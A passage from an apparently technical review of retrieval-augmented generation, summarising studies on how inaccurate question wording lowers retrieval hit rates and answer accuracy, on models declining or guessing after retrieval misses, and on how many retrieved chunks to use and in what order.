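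| Change to the question | Natural Questions, retrieval | Natural Questions, oracle | BioASQ, retrieval | BioASQ, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Formal tone | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguity | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Typing errors, 10% of words | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Typing errors, 25% of words | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

On Natural Questions, changes in the answer followed changes in retrieval for all 12 systems and all five kinds of rewording. The retrieval correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, and no oracle correlation exceeded 0.15.

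On BioASQ, typing errors still acted mainly through retrieval, but padding and ambiguity seem to have acted more through the generator. Part of the reason is that padding lowered BGE's Recall@5 only from 36% to 33%, so worse retrieval could have changed few answers. The version of BM25 that searched only the documents' text fell from 45% to 25%, probably because the extra words matched the wrong documents. With that retriever, the retrieval correlation for padding was 0.26 to 0.27, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for BGE. The same padded question can therefore fail mostly in the generator in one system and in both retrieval and generation in another.

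The result for formal tone depends even more on the retriever. The oracle correlation was higher for all three generators with BGE, while the retrieval correlation was always higher with the other three retrievers.

It isn't clear why padding made biomedical questions so much harder to read when it did little harm on the other two datasets. The model that wrote the padding was told to add related knowledge, which in medicine may bring in other drugs or diseases that compete with the real subject of the question. The ambiguity result may have a simpler explanation. Some of the questions made deliberately unclear may no longer have the same correct answer, and the oracle test would count a reasonable answer to one of them as the generator's mistake.

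Typing errors show why testing a generator without documents can be misleading. The errors hurt performance a lot in the closed-book setting, but generators that had the right documents mostly handled errors in 10% of the words. A document that spells a name correctly can show the generator what the user meant. The retriever has to interpret the misspelling without this help because it hasn't found any documents yet.

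### Why are the correlations so low?

Even the strongest correlation in the table, 0.40, is modest. Squaring it gives 0.16, which means that changes in retrieval account for about 16% of the variation in how answers changed. But a correlation of this size is compatible with a large effect. Suppose that rewording 100 questions has these results:

| | Answer lost | Answer not lost |
|---|---|---|
| Right chunk lost | 10 | 10 |
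| Right chunk not lost | 10 | 70 |

Losing the right chunk raises the risk of losing the answer from 12.5% to 50%, yet the correlation is only 0.375.

When inaccurate wording causes the retriever to miss the right chunk, answer accuracy may not fall. The original answer may already have been wrong, the generator may have learned the fact in training, or another passage may contain it. On the original BioASQ questions, the system with BGE and Llama scored 61% with a Recall@5 of 36%, so many correct answers didn't depend on finding every document labelled as relevant.

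The answer can also change when the right document is still retrieved. The generator may misread the question, or the other four documents may have become more misleading. Perçin and colleagues also cut every retrieved document to at most its first 100 words before giving it to the generator, so the generator may not see the answer even when the right document is retrieved. String matching may also have marked some correct answers wrong.

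The correlations describe which questions changed, but they can't be converted into shares of the total loss. For example, a retrieval correlation of 0.31 and an oracle correlation of 0.11 don't mean that retrieval caused three quarters of the damage. To estimate retrieval's share, researchers would need something like the test with separate wordings for the search and the prompt.

### What happens without retrieval?

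Cao and colleagues, who first posted their study in 2025 and published it in March 2026, tested a wider range of generators, nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the formality, readability, politeness and grammatical correctness of the questions. They changed grammatical correctness by adding typing errors and by translating questions into Afrikaans and back. The generators received the top five passages from one of two dense retrievers, Contriever or ModernBERT.

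The table gives each drop as a share of the original score, averaged over four datasets. The answer scores are for ModernBERT and are also averaged over the nine generators.

| Rewritten questions | Recall@5, Contriever | Recall@5, ModernBERT | Answer match, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less readable | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Less formal | 22% | 12% | 12% |
| More polite | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| With typing errors | 22% | 15% | 13% |
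| Translated and back | 19% | 20% | 28% |

For the first four kinds of rewriting, ModernBERT's recall and the quality of the answers fell by similar proportions. We would expect this if most of the damage came through retrieval, but similar average drops don't prove that it did.

Translation is the exception, since answer quality fell noticeably more than recall did. The generator also received the garbled question, which may have made its answers worse. Changes in meaning are unlikely to explain much of the drop, because 95% to 97% of the translated questions still had the original answer in the two datasets that the researchers checked by hand.

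The comparison with no retrieval used PopQA, whose questions cover well-known and obscure subjects. Rewriting the questions reduced answer match by an average of 22.53% with retrieval and 10.78% without it. Based on the detailed scores, the 22.53% average appears to exclude the polite rewrites, which did the least harm. Including them lowers it to about 19.5%. If the 10.78% average includes them, the published comparison slightly overstates the difference.

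Informal wording gives the clearest evidence of where the errors begin. It barely changed the generators' scores when they answered from memory, but with retrieval it lowered them by about 12% (ModernBERT) or 17% (Contriever). The generators could evidently process informal wording well enough to answer questions from memory. The most natural reading is therefore the one Cao and colleagues give, that the errors began in retrieval and carried over into the answers.

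Subtracting 10.78 from 22.53 doesn't give the retriever's share, though, because a generator processes a question differently when it also has passages. The typing errors in the study by Perçin and colleagues showed that the right document can correct a misreading. Misleading passages might make a vague question harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues didn't run an oracle test, which would have helped to separate these effects.

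The two percentages also describe different sets of correct answers. Without retrieval, a generator can answer only from what it learned in training, which probably covers the most famous subjects best. Those answers may stay correct under almost any wording. Retrieval adds correct answers to some obscure questions, but the system can lose these as soon as the search fails. A system with retrieval may therefore look more fragile because retrieval gave it more correct answers to lose.

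For the same reason, a larger drop doesn't mean retrieval makes the system worse. Suppose a system with retrieval answers 60% of the original questions correctly and the same generator alone answers 30%. After relative drops of 22.53% and 10.78%, the system with retrieval would still answer about 46% correctly, compared with about 27% for the generator alone.

### Do larger generators help?

A larger generator usually gave more correct answers, but it didn't reliably lose a smaller share of them when the wording changed. These are the drops in answer match on PopQA with ModernBERT:

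| Generator (billions of parameters) | Less readable | Typing errors | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 22.4% | 23.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 16.3% | 19.3% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 17.3% | 22.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 17.7% | 19.5% | 35.3% |

Size helped Qwen with hard-to-read questions but didn't help Llama. On the translated questions, all nine generators lost between 33% and 35%.

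The most likely reason is that every generator received the same passages. A model with 72 billion parameters may extract more from poor passages than one with 3 billion, but it can't change which passages were retrieved. If the passages don't contain the answer and the model didn't learn it in training, extra size doesn't help.

Cao and colleagues report that the gap between scores on original and translated questions widened as models grew. They suggest that translation may cause more trouble for larger models because these models attempt more precise reasoning, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation for the PopQA results is that the largest model started with a higher score. The smallest Qwen model fell 14 points from 44, and the largest fell 18 points from 53, so both lost about a third of their score. On the other three datasets, the largest Qwen model lost a smaller share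 than the smallest one did.

A larger generator can still be worthwhile. On the hard-to-read PopQA questions, the largest Qwen model scored 0.471, almost the same as the 0.474 the smallest model scored on the original questions.

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the generator separately from retrieval in *RARE*, a benchmark unrelated to Cho and Lee's benchmark of the same name. Its questions concern company filings, economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes. In one test, the researchers always gave the generator the right chunks but altered the questions with typing errors, synonyms, different grammar or irrelevant information. The score is the share of these altered questions that the generator answered correctly.

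| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.549 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3 | 0.575 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.563 | 0.645 |

Within each family, the scores rose with every increase in model size. Larger generators therefore seem to handle reworded questions better when they have the right chunk, which supports the idea that missing chunks limited them in the PopQA tests. But the scores don't measure how much accuracy each model lost to the rewording. A model that fails 35% of the reworded questions may have failed most of them in the original wording too, and larger models may just be better at finding an answer in a chunk.

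Zeng and colleagues also kept the question the same and changed the documents, which did more damage than changing the question. In some of these tests, they removed the answer from the right chunk but left the rest. A reliable generator should then answer from memory if it can and otherwise say that the information isn't there, as its instructions required. The generators often did neither. When retrieval misses the answer, the user can therefore get a wrong answer instead of a warning.

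The newest generators tested in these studies, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, date from 2025, and Perçin and colleagues used small, older models. Current leading models probably misread fewer reworded questions and may be better at recognizing when the passages don't contain the answer. These improvements would reduce errors made by the generator, but not those made in the first search.

### Questions that need several facts

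A multi-hop question requires the system to combine facts from more than one chunk. For example, one prompt in *RARE* is a question about the main export sector of a country described only as having faced a risk from supply chain disruptions in a particular quarter. The system needs one chunk to identify the country and another to find its exports.

Zeng and colleagues tested 3,000 single-hop and 3,000 multi-hop questions. The generators generally scored lower on the multi-hop questions even when they had all the right chunks, so retrieval can't be the only problem. The gap tended to be wider for smaller models. A multi-hop question refers to the linking fact indirectly, and a generator that misreads the reference may, for example, look up the exports of the wrong country.

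Multi-hop questions are harder in any wording, so their lower scores don't show that rewording harms them more. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare how far each group's scores drop when its questions are reworded.

Retrieval losses should also be larger when a question needs more than one chunk. For example, if rewording lowers the chance of finding each of two chunks from 80% to 60%, and the two searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding both falls from 64% to 36%. That is a relative drop of 44%, compared with 25% for a question that needs only one chunk. In practice, the searches are probably not independent, since the same vague term can make both chunks harder to find.

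### Different wordings, different answers

Average scores can hide many of the changes that rewording causes, because some answers improve while others get worse. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how often a model changed its answer to the same item. In one test, models had to choose the factually correct continuation of a text, presented in ten automatic paraphrases and without retrieval. The accuracy of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) stayed close to 48%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points across the paraphrases, but its choice varied between paraphrases for 42% of the items.

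To separate stable errors from unstable ones, the researchers calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of an item produce the same choice. An item counts as consistent if this probability is at least 0.8. With ten paraphrases, at least nine must produce the same choice. Consistent items can be right or wrong. The researchers classify all other items as random, even when the answer to the original wording is correct.

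Ganesh and colleagues then added BM25 retrieval from Wikipedia. More items became consistently right, so retrieval reduced errors overall. But many items that had been consistently wrong became random, and fewer moved the other way. Random items were much more likely than others to have different documents retrieved for different paraphrases. This shows the retrieval route in individual answers, where new wording brings in different documents, which lead to a different choice.

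When an error is unstable, two operators who describe the same fault in different words may get different procedures, each with its own sources, and neither has an obvious reason to doubt the answer. Someone who asks twice in different words is more likely to notice an unstable error than a stable one, which would look the same both times.

The size of this effect in current systems is uncertain. The researchers used older models and multiple-choice tests. They didn't check whether the automatic paraphrases kept the original questions' meaning, so some answers may have been right to change. They also tested retrieval only with BM25, and a good dense retriever might return the same documents for more of the paraphrases.

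## In what sense does retrieval cap the quality of the answer?

The ship's system found the right chunk for 41% of accurate questions but gave all the steps for as many as 64% of them. These figures seem to conflict with the way developers often describe the retriever, as a limit on the whole system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts this strongly: "A perfect generator cannot compensate for irrelevant retrievals." If that were always true, no more than 41% of the answers could have been correct. Separating the answers that follow a hit from those that follow a miss helps show whether the conflict is real.

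### Accuracy after a hit and after a miss

Let h be the hit rate, a₁ the share of answers that are correct after a hit, and a₀ the share that are correct after a miss. Every question is one or the other, so the overall accuracy A is a weighted average:

A = h × a₁ + (1 − h) × a₀

This holds for any system, regardless of why it succeeds or fails. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) calls a₁ "Acc|Hit". When a question needs several passages, the paper counts a hit only if all of them are in the top k.

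The strong version of the idea assumes that a₀ is 0, meaning the model cannot answer correctly from the wrong passages. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) state this assumption openly in *Decide Then Retrieve*. Accuracy is then h × a₁, and since a₁ can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed the hit rate. They conclude that a system should search only if h × a₁ is higher than the model's chance of answering correctly from memory.

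If a₀ is above 0, accuracy can exceed the hit rate. The ceiling for a given retriever is the accuracy it would allow if the generator answered correctly after every hit:

h + (1 − h) × a₀

In the invented example below, a₁ is 0.90 and a₀ is 0.20, and inaccurate wording lowers only the hit rate.

| | Accurate wording | Inaccurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Correct answers after a hit | 0.72 | 0.45 |
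| Correct answers after a miss | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Ceiling for this retriever | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The hit rate falls by 30 percentage points but accuracy falls by only 21, because each lost hit lowers the expected number of correct answers by a₁ − a₀, or 0.7. Here a₁ is the accuracy when retrieval hits and a₀ is the accuracy when it misses. If a₀ were 0, accuracy would fall by 27 points, from 0.72 to 0.45.

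The oracle setting gives a different ceiling. Perçin and colleagues call it an upper bound for the system because it keeps the generator and replaces the retriever with a perfect one. The formula above instead keeps the retriever and assumes a generator that always answers correctly when retrieval succeeds. In their biomedical system, the generator that scored 61% despite low recall reached 71% in the oracle setting, so perfect retrieval would have added only about 10 percentage points.

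### Splitting the loss from rewording

Rewording can also change how well the generator answers after a hit or a miss. If primes mark the values for inaccurate wording, the total loss splits into three parts:

A − A′ = (h − h′)(a₁ − a₀) + h′(a₁ − a₁′) + (1 − h′)(a₀ − a₀′)

Suppose that in the example above, inaccurate wording also lowers a₁ from 0.90 to 0.84 and a₀ from 0.20 to 0.18.

| Part of the loss | What it measures | Example |
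|---|---|---|
| (h − h′)(a₁ − a₀) | Lost hits, multiplied by how much a hit helps | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 |
| h′(a₁ − a₁′) | Worse answers when the retriever still finds the right chunk | 0.50 × 0.06 = 0.03 |
| (1 − h′)(a₀ − a₀′) | Worse answers when it doesn't | 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01 |

Accuracy falls by 0.25, from 0.76 to 0.51, mostly because of lost hits. The exact split depends on how each lost hit is valued. Valuing each at a₁′ − a₀′ instead attributes 0.198 to lost hits, and the other two parts increase so that the total is still 0.25.

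A bigger problem is that rewording changes which questions the retriever misses. With accurate wording, the misses may be mostly obscure questions that the model can't answer from memory. Inaccurate wording then adds misses on easier questions, so a₀′ can be higher than a₀ even though the generator understands the questions no better. The chunks retrieved alongside the right one may also become more misleading, which lowers a₁′ even though the retriever is at fault. The three parts always add up to the total loss, but attributing them to the retriever or the generator takes further evidence, such as a test that changes the wording in the search and the prompt separately.

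### Did the ship's system break the ceiling?

Even if every hit led to a complete answer, hits could account for only 41 of the 64 percentage points. The other 23 would have to come from the 59% of questions where retrieval missed, so a₀ would be at least 0.23 / 0.59, or about 0.39.

However, the two figures come from different sets of runs. The 64% comes from answers that Rossi and colleagues read by hand, all from one generator answering questions that named the document. Some of the questions behind the 41% may not have named it, and repeating the calculation for all four kinds of question suggests that this matters. The last column is from the test with the procedure removed, so no search could find it.

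| Question | Hit rate | All steps | Lowest possible a₀ | All steps, procedure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, document named | 41% | 64% | 0.39 | 36% |
| Inaccurate, document named | 19% | 48% | 0.36 | 28% |
| Accurate, document not named | 41% | 44% | 0.05 | 16% |
| Inaccurate, document not named | 19% | 24% | 0.06 | 12% |

The last column measures a₀ fairly directly. For questions that named the document, it is lower than the lowest possible a₀, which is impossible if all the figures come from the same runs. Most likely, naming the document raised the hit rate above 41% and 19%. For questions that didn't name it, the figures are consistent. The value of 0.39 is therefore probably too high, but a₀ was still well above zero.

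The last two rows also allow a rough estimate of how the synonyms lowered answer accuracy. If a₀ was 0.16 for accurate questions and 0.12 for inaccurate ones, a₁ must have been about 0.84 and 0.75 respectively. On those figures, about 15 of the 20 points lost came from fewer hits, 2 from worse answers after a hit and 3 from worse answers after a miss. Each answer counts for four points here, so the two smaller losses could easily be due to chance.

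Cho and Lee provide a cleaner test of how retrieval limits answer quality, because they measured both in the same runs. They gave GPT-5 Mini the results of nine retrievers in turn and averaged the scores. A hit here means that the top ten chunks contained all the information needed to answer the question.

| Collection | Hit rate | Correct answers | Correct with no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.9% | 80.8% | 73.7% |
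| Company finance | 42.5% | 55.9% | 42.3% |
| US federal law | 34.8% | 45.8% | 26.1% |
| Patents | 60.6% | 58.4% | 25.0% |

In finance and law, the system answered more questions correctly than it had hits, so the hit rate was not a strict ceiling, and a₀ must have been at least 0.23 in finance and 0.17 in law. For Wikipedia and patents, accuracy stayed just under the hit rate, but this doesn't prove that the hit rate capped it, because some misses led to correct answers and a similar number of hits led to wrong ones. Patents were hard to use even when retrieval succeeded. On patent questions that GPT-5 Mini couldn't answer from memory, it was right only 71.3% of the time after a hit, compared with 82% to 83% for such questions in finance and law.

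### Where do correct answers come from after a miss?

In *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested RAG on 436 questions about combustion science, each written from one segment of a scientific text. The retriever found that segment in its top five for 43.7% of the questions. Accuracy was about 70% when it found the segment and 50% when it missed. Weighting these figures by how often each case occurred gives roughly the measured overall accuracy of 58%. Similar chunks are one source of the correct answers after a miss.

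An a₀ of 0.50 is surprisingly high, because the models answered only 23% of these questions correctly with no documents. The researchers had discarded or rewritten questions that GPT-5 could answer from memory. Accuracy fell to 21% when the search covered only combustion texts that didn't contain the answers. The chunks retrieved in a miss must therefore have contained useful information, perhaps the same fact from a different paper. Yang and colleagues describe a "hard ceiling" of about 60% for simple RAG, but the formula gives a ceiling of about 72% for this retriever. A generator that made better use of its hits could get closer to 72%.

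A model can also answer from its own knowledge, but it doesn't always do so. Cho and Lee looked at questions that GPT-5 Mini answered correctly from memory but for which retrieval was incomplete. It still got about half of them right in the three specialist collections, but only 9.6% on Wikipedia, because there it usually declined to answer when the passages were insufficient.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an even more extreme case. With no passages, a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly. When it was given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The two conditions needed different instructions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the instruction clearly mattered more than what the model knew. Ordinary retrieval did similar damage on a smaller scale. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model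 named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with the retrieved ones.

Guessing accounts for some of the rest. A yes-or-no question gives a guesser a 50% chance, and many repair questions are nearly as easy to guess. When Rossi and colleagues emptied the collection, Qwen still gave all the steps for 28% of the accurate questions that named the document. Qwen had probably never seen the private manuals, but some of their procedures are as simple as "Replace faulty touch screen", which anyone who knows a little about machines might suggest.

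Given these sources, a₀ should be close to zero when the fact is private or too recent for the model to have learned, appears in only one place, and is hard to guess. Examples are a torque setting, a part number or a deadline that changed last month. For questions like these, the hit rate is very nearly a strict ceiling on accuracy. The same is true for a generator that obeys an instruction to answer only from the retrieved text, unless another chunk contains the answer.

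### Does the model admit that the answer is missing?

A retrieval miss can lead to a wrong answer or no answer, and the formula for accuracy counts both as failures. The two are very different for someone repairing a pump. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts them separately.

A broader test than a hit is whether the retrieved text is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question, even if it doesn't include the chunk that somebody labelled as right. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, which points to Paris, France. Text can be sufficient even when the answer it supports is wrong, so a rater can judge sufficiency without knowing the correct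 answer.

People labelled 115 deliberately difficult questions in this way. For the 52 with insufficient text, the models responded as follows:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

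When the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, Claude was correct 85.7% of the time and wrong 3.2% of the time, while GPT-4o was correct 82.5% and wrong 12.7% of the time. Suppose that loose wording turns 30 of every 100 questions from sufficient to insufficient, and that the models answer them at the same rates as the other questions in each group. Claude would then give about 23 fewer correct answers, 10 more wrong ones and 13 more refusals. GPT-4o would give about 18 fewer correct answers and only one more wrong one, with refusals making up the rest. The same retrieval loss can therefore be much more dangerous with one generator than with another.

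The models did much better on three standard test sets, where the larger ones answered between a third and three fifths of the questions correctly despite insufficient text. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of this. But many correct answers remained after they removed the questions that the models could answer without documents. Sometimes the text supplied one fact and the model had learned the other in training. Some of the text labelled "insufficient" may also have contained the answer, because a model labelled these sets. Its labels had matched people's on 93% of the 115 difficult questions.

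Joren and colleagues also found that retrieved text can make a model less likely to decline to answer. Claude declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is desirable, since the text often contained the answer, but the models also answered many questions for which the text didn't provide enough information.

Reported rates of this vary widely across later studies. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro groups of Wikipedia pages that lacked the relevant page and instructed it to reply "Answer not found in the given context" in such cases. It still gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference.

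*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) found almost the opposite with three much smaller models. For 1,000 questions, Setiawan replaced the right passages with five others that the retriever had ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer. Models explicitly instructed to abstain answered at most 3% of the questions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a consistent result.

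The amount of text may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues used large groups of whole pages, which offer many more partial matches than five passages. *IRB* (2026) found that models refused less often as the number of retrieved documents grew, so both correct and incorrect answers increased. The response format may matter too, since Setiawan's models had to enter either "answer" or "abstain" every time, which made the choice explicit. Some of Wang and colleagues' pages may also have contained the answer without being labelled as containing it, in which case answering was reasonable.

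Systems that can search several times still face the problem. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the right passages for 400 questions from each of three test sets and ran two such systems. They declined to answer 77% and 83% of the questions, answered 13% and 8% incorrectly, and answered the remaining 9% to 11% correctly. Here too, a₀ was far below the model's accuracy without any retrieval, which was 51% on questions from the same test sets.

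Developers therefore partly decide how a system behaves after a miss. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested RAG products, including the commercial system CustomGPT.ai, on questions whose answers were deliberately left out of the collection. The products answered between 0% and 98% of these questions anyway. A strict policy of refusing to answer after a miss reduces wrong answers, but it also loses correct ones that the model would have recalled from memory or guessed. That is probably a good trade on a ship or in a hospital, but loose wording then leads to more refusals, including for questions whose answers are in the collection.

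The figures from Joren and colleagues and Wang and colleagues are for models released in 2024, and current leading models may well be more reliable at declining to answer. A model also need not refuse the whole question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* studies questions that the text only partly covers, where the model should answer the covered parts and decline the rest. This would suit a question about a repair procedure when only the first half of the procedure is in the top k.

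### Correct answers and checkable answers

A correct answer after a retrieval miss may still be of limited use. If the model guesses the right remedy, none of the four retrieved chunks confirms it, and the operator can't tell it from a wrong guess. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) even counts an answer from the model's training as an error when the documents don't contain it. In one of its examples, a model does a calculation with financial figures from its training when it should have responded that it lacked the information.

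Retrieval strictly limits how often a system can give correct answers that users can check against the retrieved text. However good the generator is, the share of such answers can't exceed the share of questions for which retrieval finds text supporting the correct answer. This limit equals the hit rate when only one chunk contains the answer, and is higher when other chunks contain it too.

Inaccurate wording therefore makes correct answers both rarer and harder to trust. In the example with hit rates of 0.80 and 0.50, about 5% of correct answers follow a retrieval miss when the wording is accurate (0.04 of 0.76), compared with 18% when it is inaccurate (0.10 of 0.55). If only the right chunk contains the answer, the sources shown with these answers don't support them.

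Users can't easily tell which answers these are, because the system displays sources either way. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* found that most wrong answers came with retrieved sources attached. Rossi and colleagues recommend that systems used where safety matters clearly separate retrieved content from inferred content. This is easy when the generator copies or invents a procedure, but harder when it adapts one for a similar fault, because each step may have a real source in the manual and still be wrong for the pump in question.

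## How much is recovered by retrieving more or ranking better?

When a reworded question causes a miss, the right chunk may rank just below the cutoff, such as sixth when the generator receives five chunks, or it may rank thousands of places lower. Passing a few more chunks to the generator or reranking the results can recover a chunk that just missed the cutoff. If the chunk is thousands of places down, the developer has to change the question, the retriever or the chunks themselves.

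### Does the right chunk slide down the list or disappear?

Wording errors mostly push the passage with the answer further down the ranking. Cao and colleagues checked how often their retrievers found such a passage in the top 5, 10, 20 and 100 results. Typing errors lowered Contriever's recall by 22.2% at k = 5 and by 12.0% at k = 100. The table gives each drop as a share of recall on the original questions at the same k, averaged over four datasets.

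| Rewritten questions | Retriever | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With typing errors | Contriever | 22% | 20% | 17% | 12% |
| With typing errors | ModernBERT | 15% | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| Less formal | ModernBERT | 12% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Translated and back | ModernBERT | 20% | 17% | 15% | 10% |

With ModernBERT, retrieving ten passages for the reworded questions gave recall at least as high as retrieving five for the originals in 11 of the 20 combinations of dataset and rewriting. Retrieving 20 passages was enough in 18. Both exceptions were in PopQA. Its questions with typing errors fell just short, while its translated questions reached a recall of only 0.567 with 20 passages, compared with 0.628 for the originals with five.

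The true recovery is probably a little smaller, because 100 passages are more likely than five to contain the answer's text by accident.

In practice, retrieving more chunks can't recover all the ones that were missed. BM25 scores a chunk zero if it shares no words with the question, so no reasonable k will include it. A dense retriever ranks every chunk but can put the right one very low. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid statements in long texts, such as one saying that someone had been vegan for years. They then asked who couldn't eat brandade, a dish of salted cod. To find everything needed for questions like this in a million-character text, the system had to retrieve more than 202,000 characters. These questions require an inference as well as using different words, so an ordinary synonym would rarely push a chunk so far down the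 ranking.

### What do the extra chunks cost?

Extra chunks make each answer slower and more expensive, and they can mislead the generator. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) gave a model a single passage that did not contain the answer and measured how misleading it was by the probability that the model would answer anyway. With dense retrievers, over 60% of questions had at least one passage in the top ten for which this probability exceeded 0.8. Adding one such passage to a prompt that also contained the right one lowered accuracy from about 80% to between 72% and 75% on average, depending on its position. Better retrievers found more right passages but also more misleading ones, because both kinds closely resemble what the user asked for.

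Prompt length itself might also do harm. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tested this with prompts of 20 snippets, one of which contained the answer. In one version, the other 19 were the wrong snippets that BM25 ranked highest. In the other, the researchers replaced 15 of those 19 with low-ranked snippets of similar length.

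| Snippets in the prompt | F1, Phi-2 | F1, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one with the answer | 0.704 | 0.683 |
| With 19 high-ranked wrong snippets | 0.459 | 0.387 |
| With 4 high-ranked and 15 low-ranked wrong snippets | 0.516 | 0.455 |

The replacement recovered about 23% of the lost F1 for both models, so misleading content does harm beyond the effect of added length. Most of the loss remained, partly because the context still contained four strong distractors and probably also because of the amount of text. Both models are small, and the benefit for Qwen nearly vanished when the snippets were 80 words long instead of 50.

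These costs can outweigh the gain in hits. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) ran a system 56 times with different settings. As the number of retrieved chunks rose from two to five, the average hit rate rose from 0.726 to 0.834, but F1 peaked at 0.540 with three chunks and fell to 0.426 with five.

That decline may be due more to the generator than to retrieval. Muthyam used FLAN-T5-base, a small, old model, and limited its input to 512 tokens. The prompt put the question after the chunks, so when the chunks filled most of the space, the software may have cut off the question. The results fit this explanation especially well with 120-token chunks and k set to five, where the selected text contained the answer for 81.8% of questions, the highest share of any setting, but exact match was only 19.6%.

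Models with room for more passages usually benefit from them. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that rewrote the questions) tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, with between 5 and 100 passages per question. For most models, accuracy generally rose with the number of passages, but the models also got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly with fewer. A system that could pick the best answer from all the passage counts it had tried would gain much more accuracy than one that simply retrieved more passages.

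Banerjee and colleagues found the same upward trend with more recent models. They used 50 questions, so each one counts for two percentage points. Each question needed two to four facts from different news articles.

| Chunks | All facts retrieved | Correct, GPT-5 | Correct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Correct, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
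| 25 | 44% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
| 100 | 64% | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| 200 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 70% |

However, retrieving more chunks made the answers harder to check. When Banerjee and colleagues also asked for citations, GPT-5 gave a correct answer and cited every supporting line for 34% of questions with four chunks, but only 22% with 200. The rates for the other two models also fell. An operator who relies on citations might prefer fewer chunks, even if fewer answers are correct.

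None of these studies of k reworded the questions. Inaccurate questions should gain more from a larger k, because their right chunks are more often in sixth to twentieth place. For accurate questions whose right chunk already ranks first, a larger k helps little and may add distractors. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues against a fixed k for a similar reason, but choosing k for each question requires estimating how far down the right chunk ranks.

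### Does the position in the prompt still matter?

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the prompt. This could add to the harm from inaccurate wording, which may move the right chunk from first place to the middle of the list if the system lists chunks in order of rank.

Later tests suggest that order matters little when k is small. Cuconasu and colleagues moved one relevant passage through five positions among weak distractors, and the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model varied only between 79.0% and 82.7%. When they used real search results, no deliberate order was significantly better than a random one. They explain that misleading passages also do more harm in the positions a model favours, so putting the top-ranked passages there can both help and hurt accuracy. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues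 also found similar average accuracy for passages in ranked, reversed and random order. Most of the models they tested did slightly better with the reversed order, which puts the highest-ranked passages next to the question.

The position of the right document still matters in some longer prompts. *BERAG* (2026) tested questions about images with 20 retrieved documents. The older Qwen2-VL did badly when the right document was in fifth to twelfth place. The newer Qwen3-VL did better overall, but still did much better when the right document was in the first four places. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the drop in accuracy for information in the middle was clearest in shorter inputs, while in longer ones accuracy fell when the relevant page came early. No single document order therefore suits every model and length, and a developer who raises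 k from 5 to 20 should test the order again.

### When can a long prompt replace retrieval?

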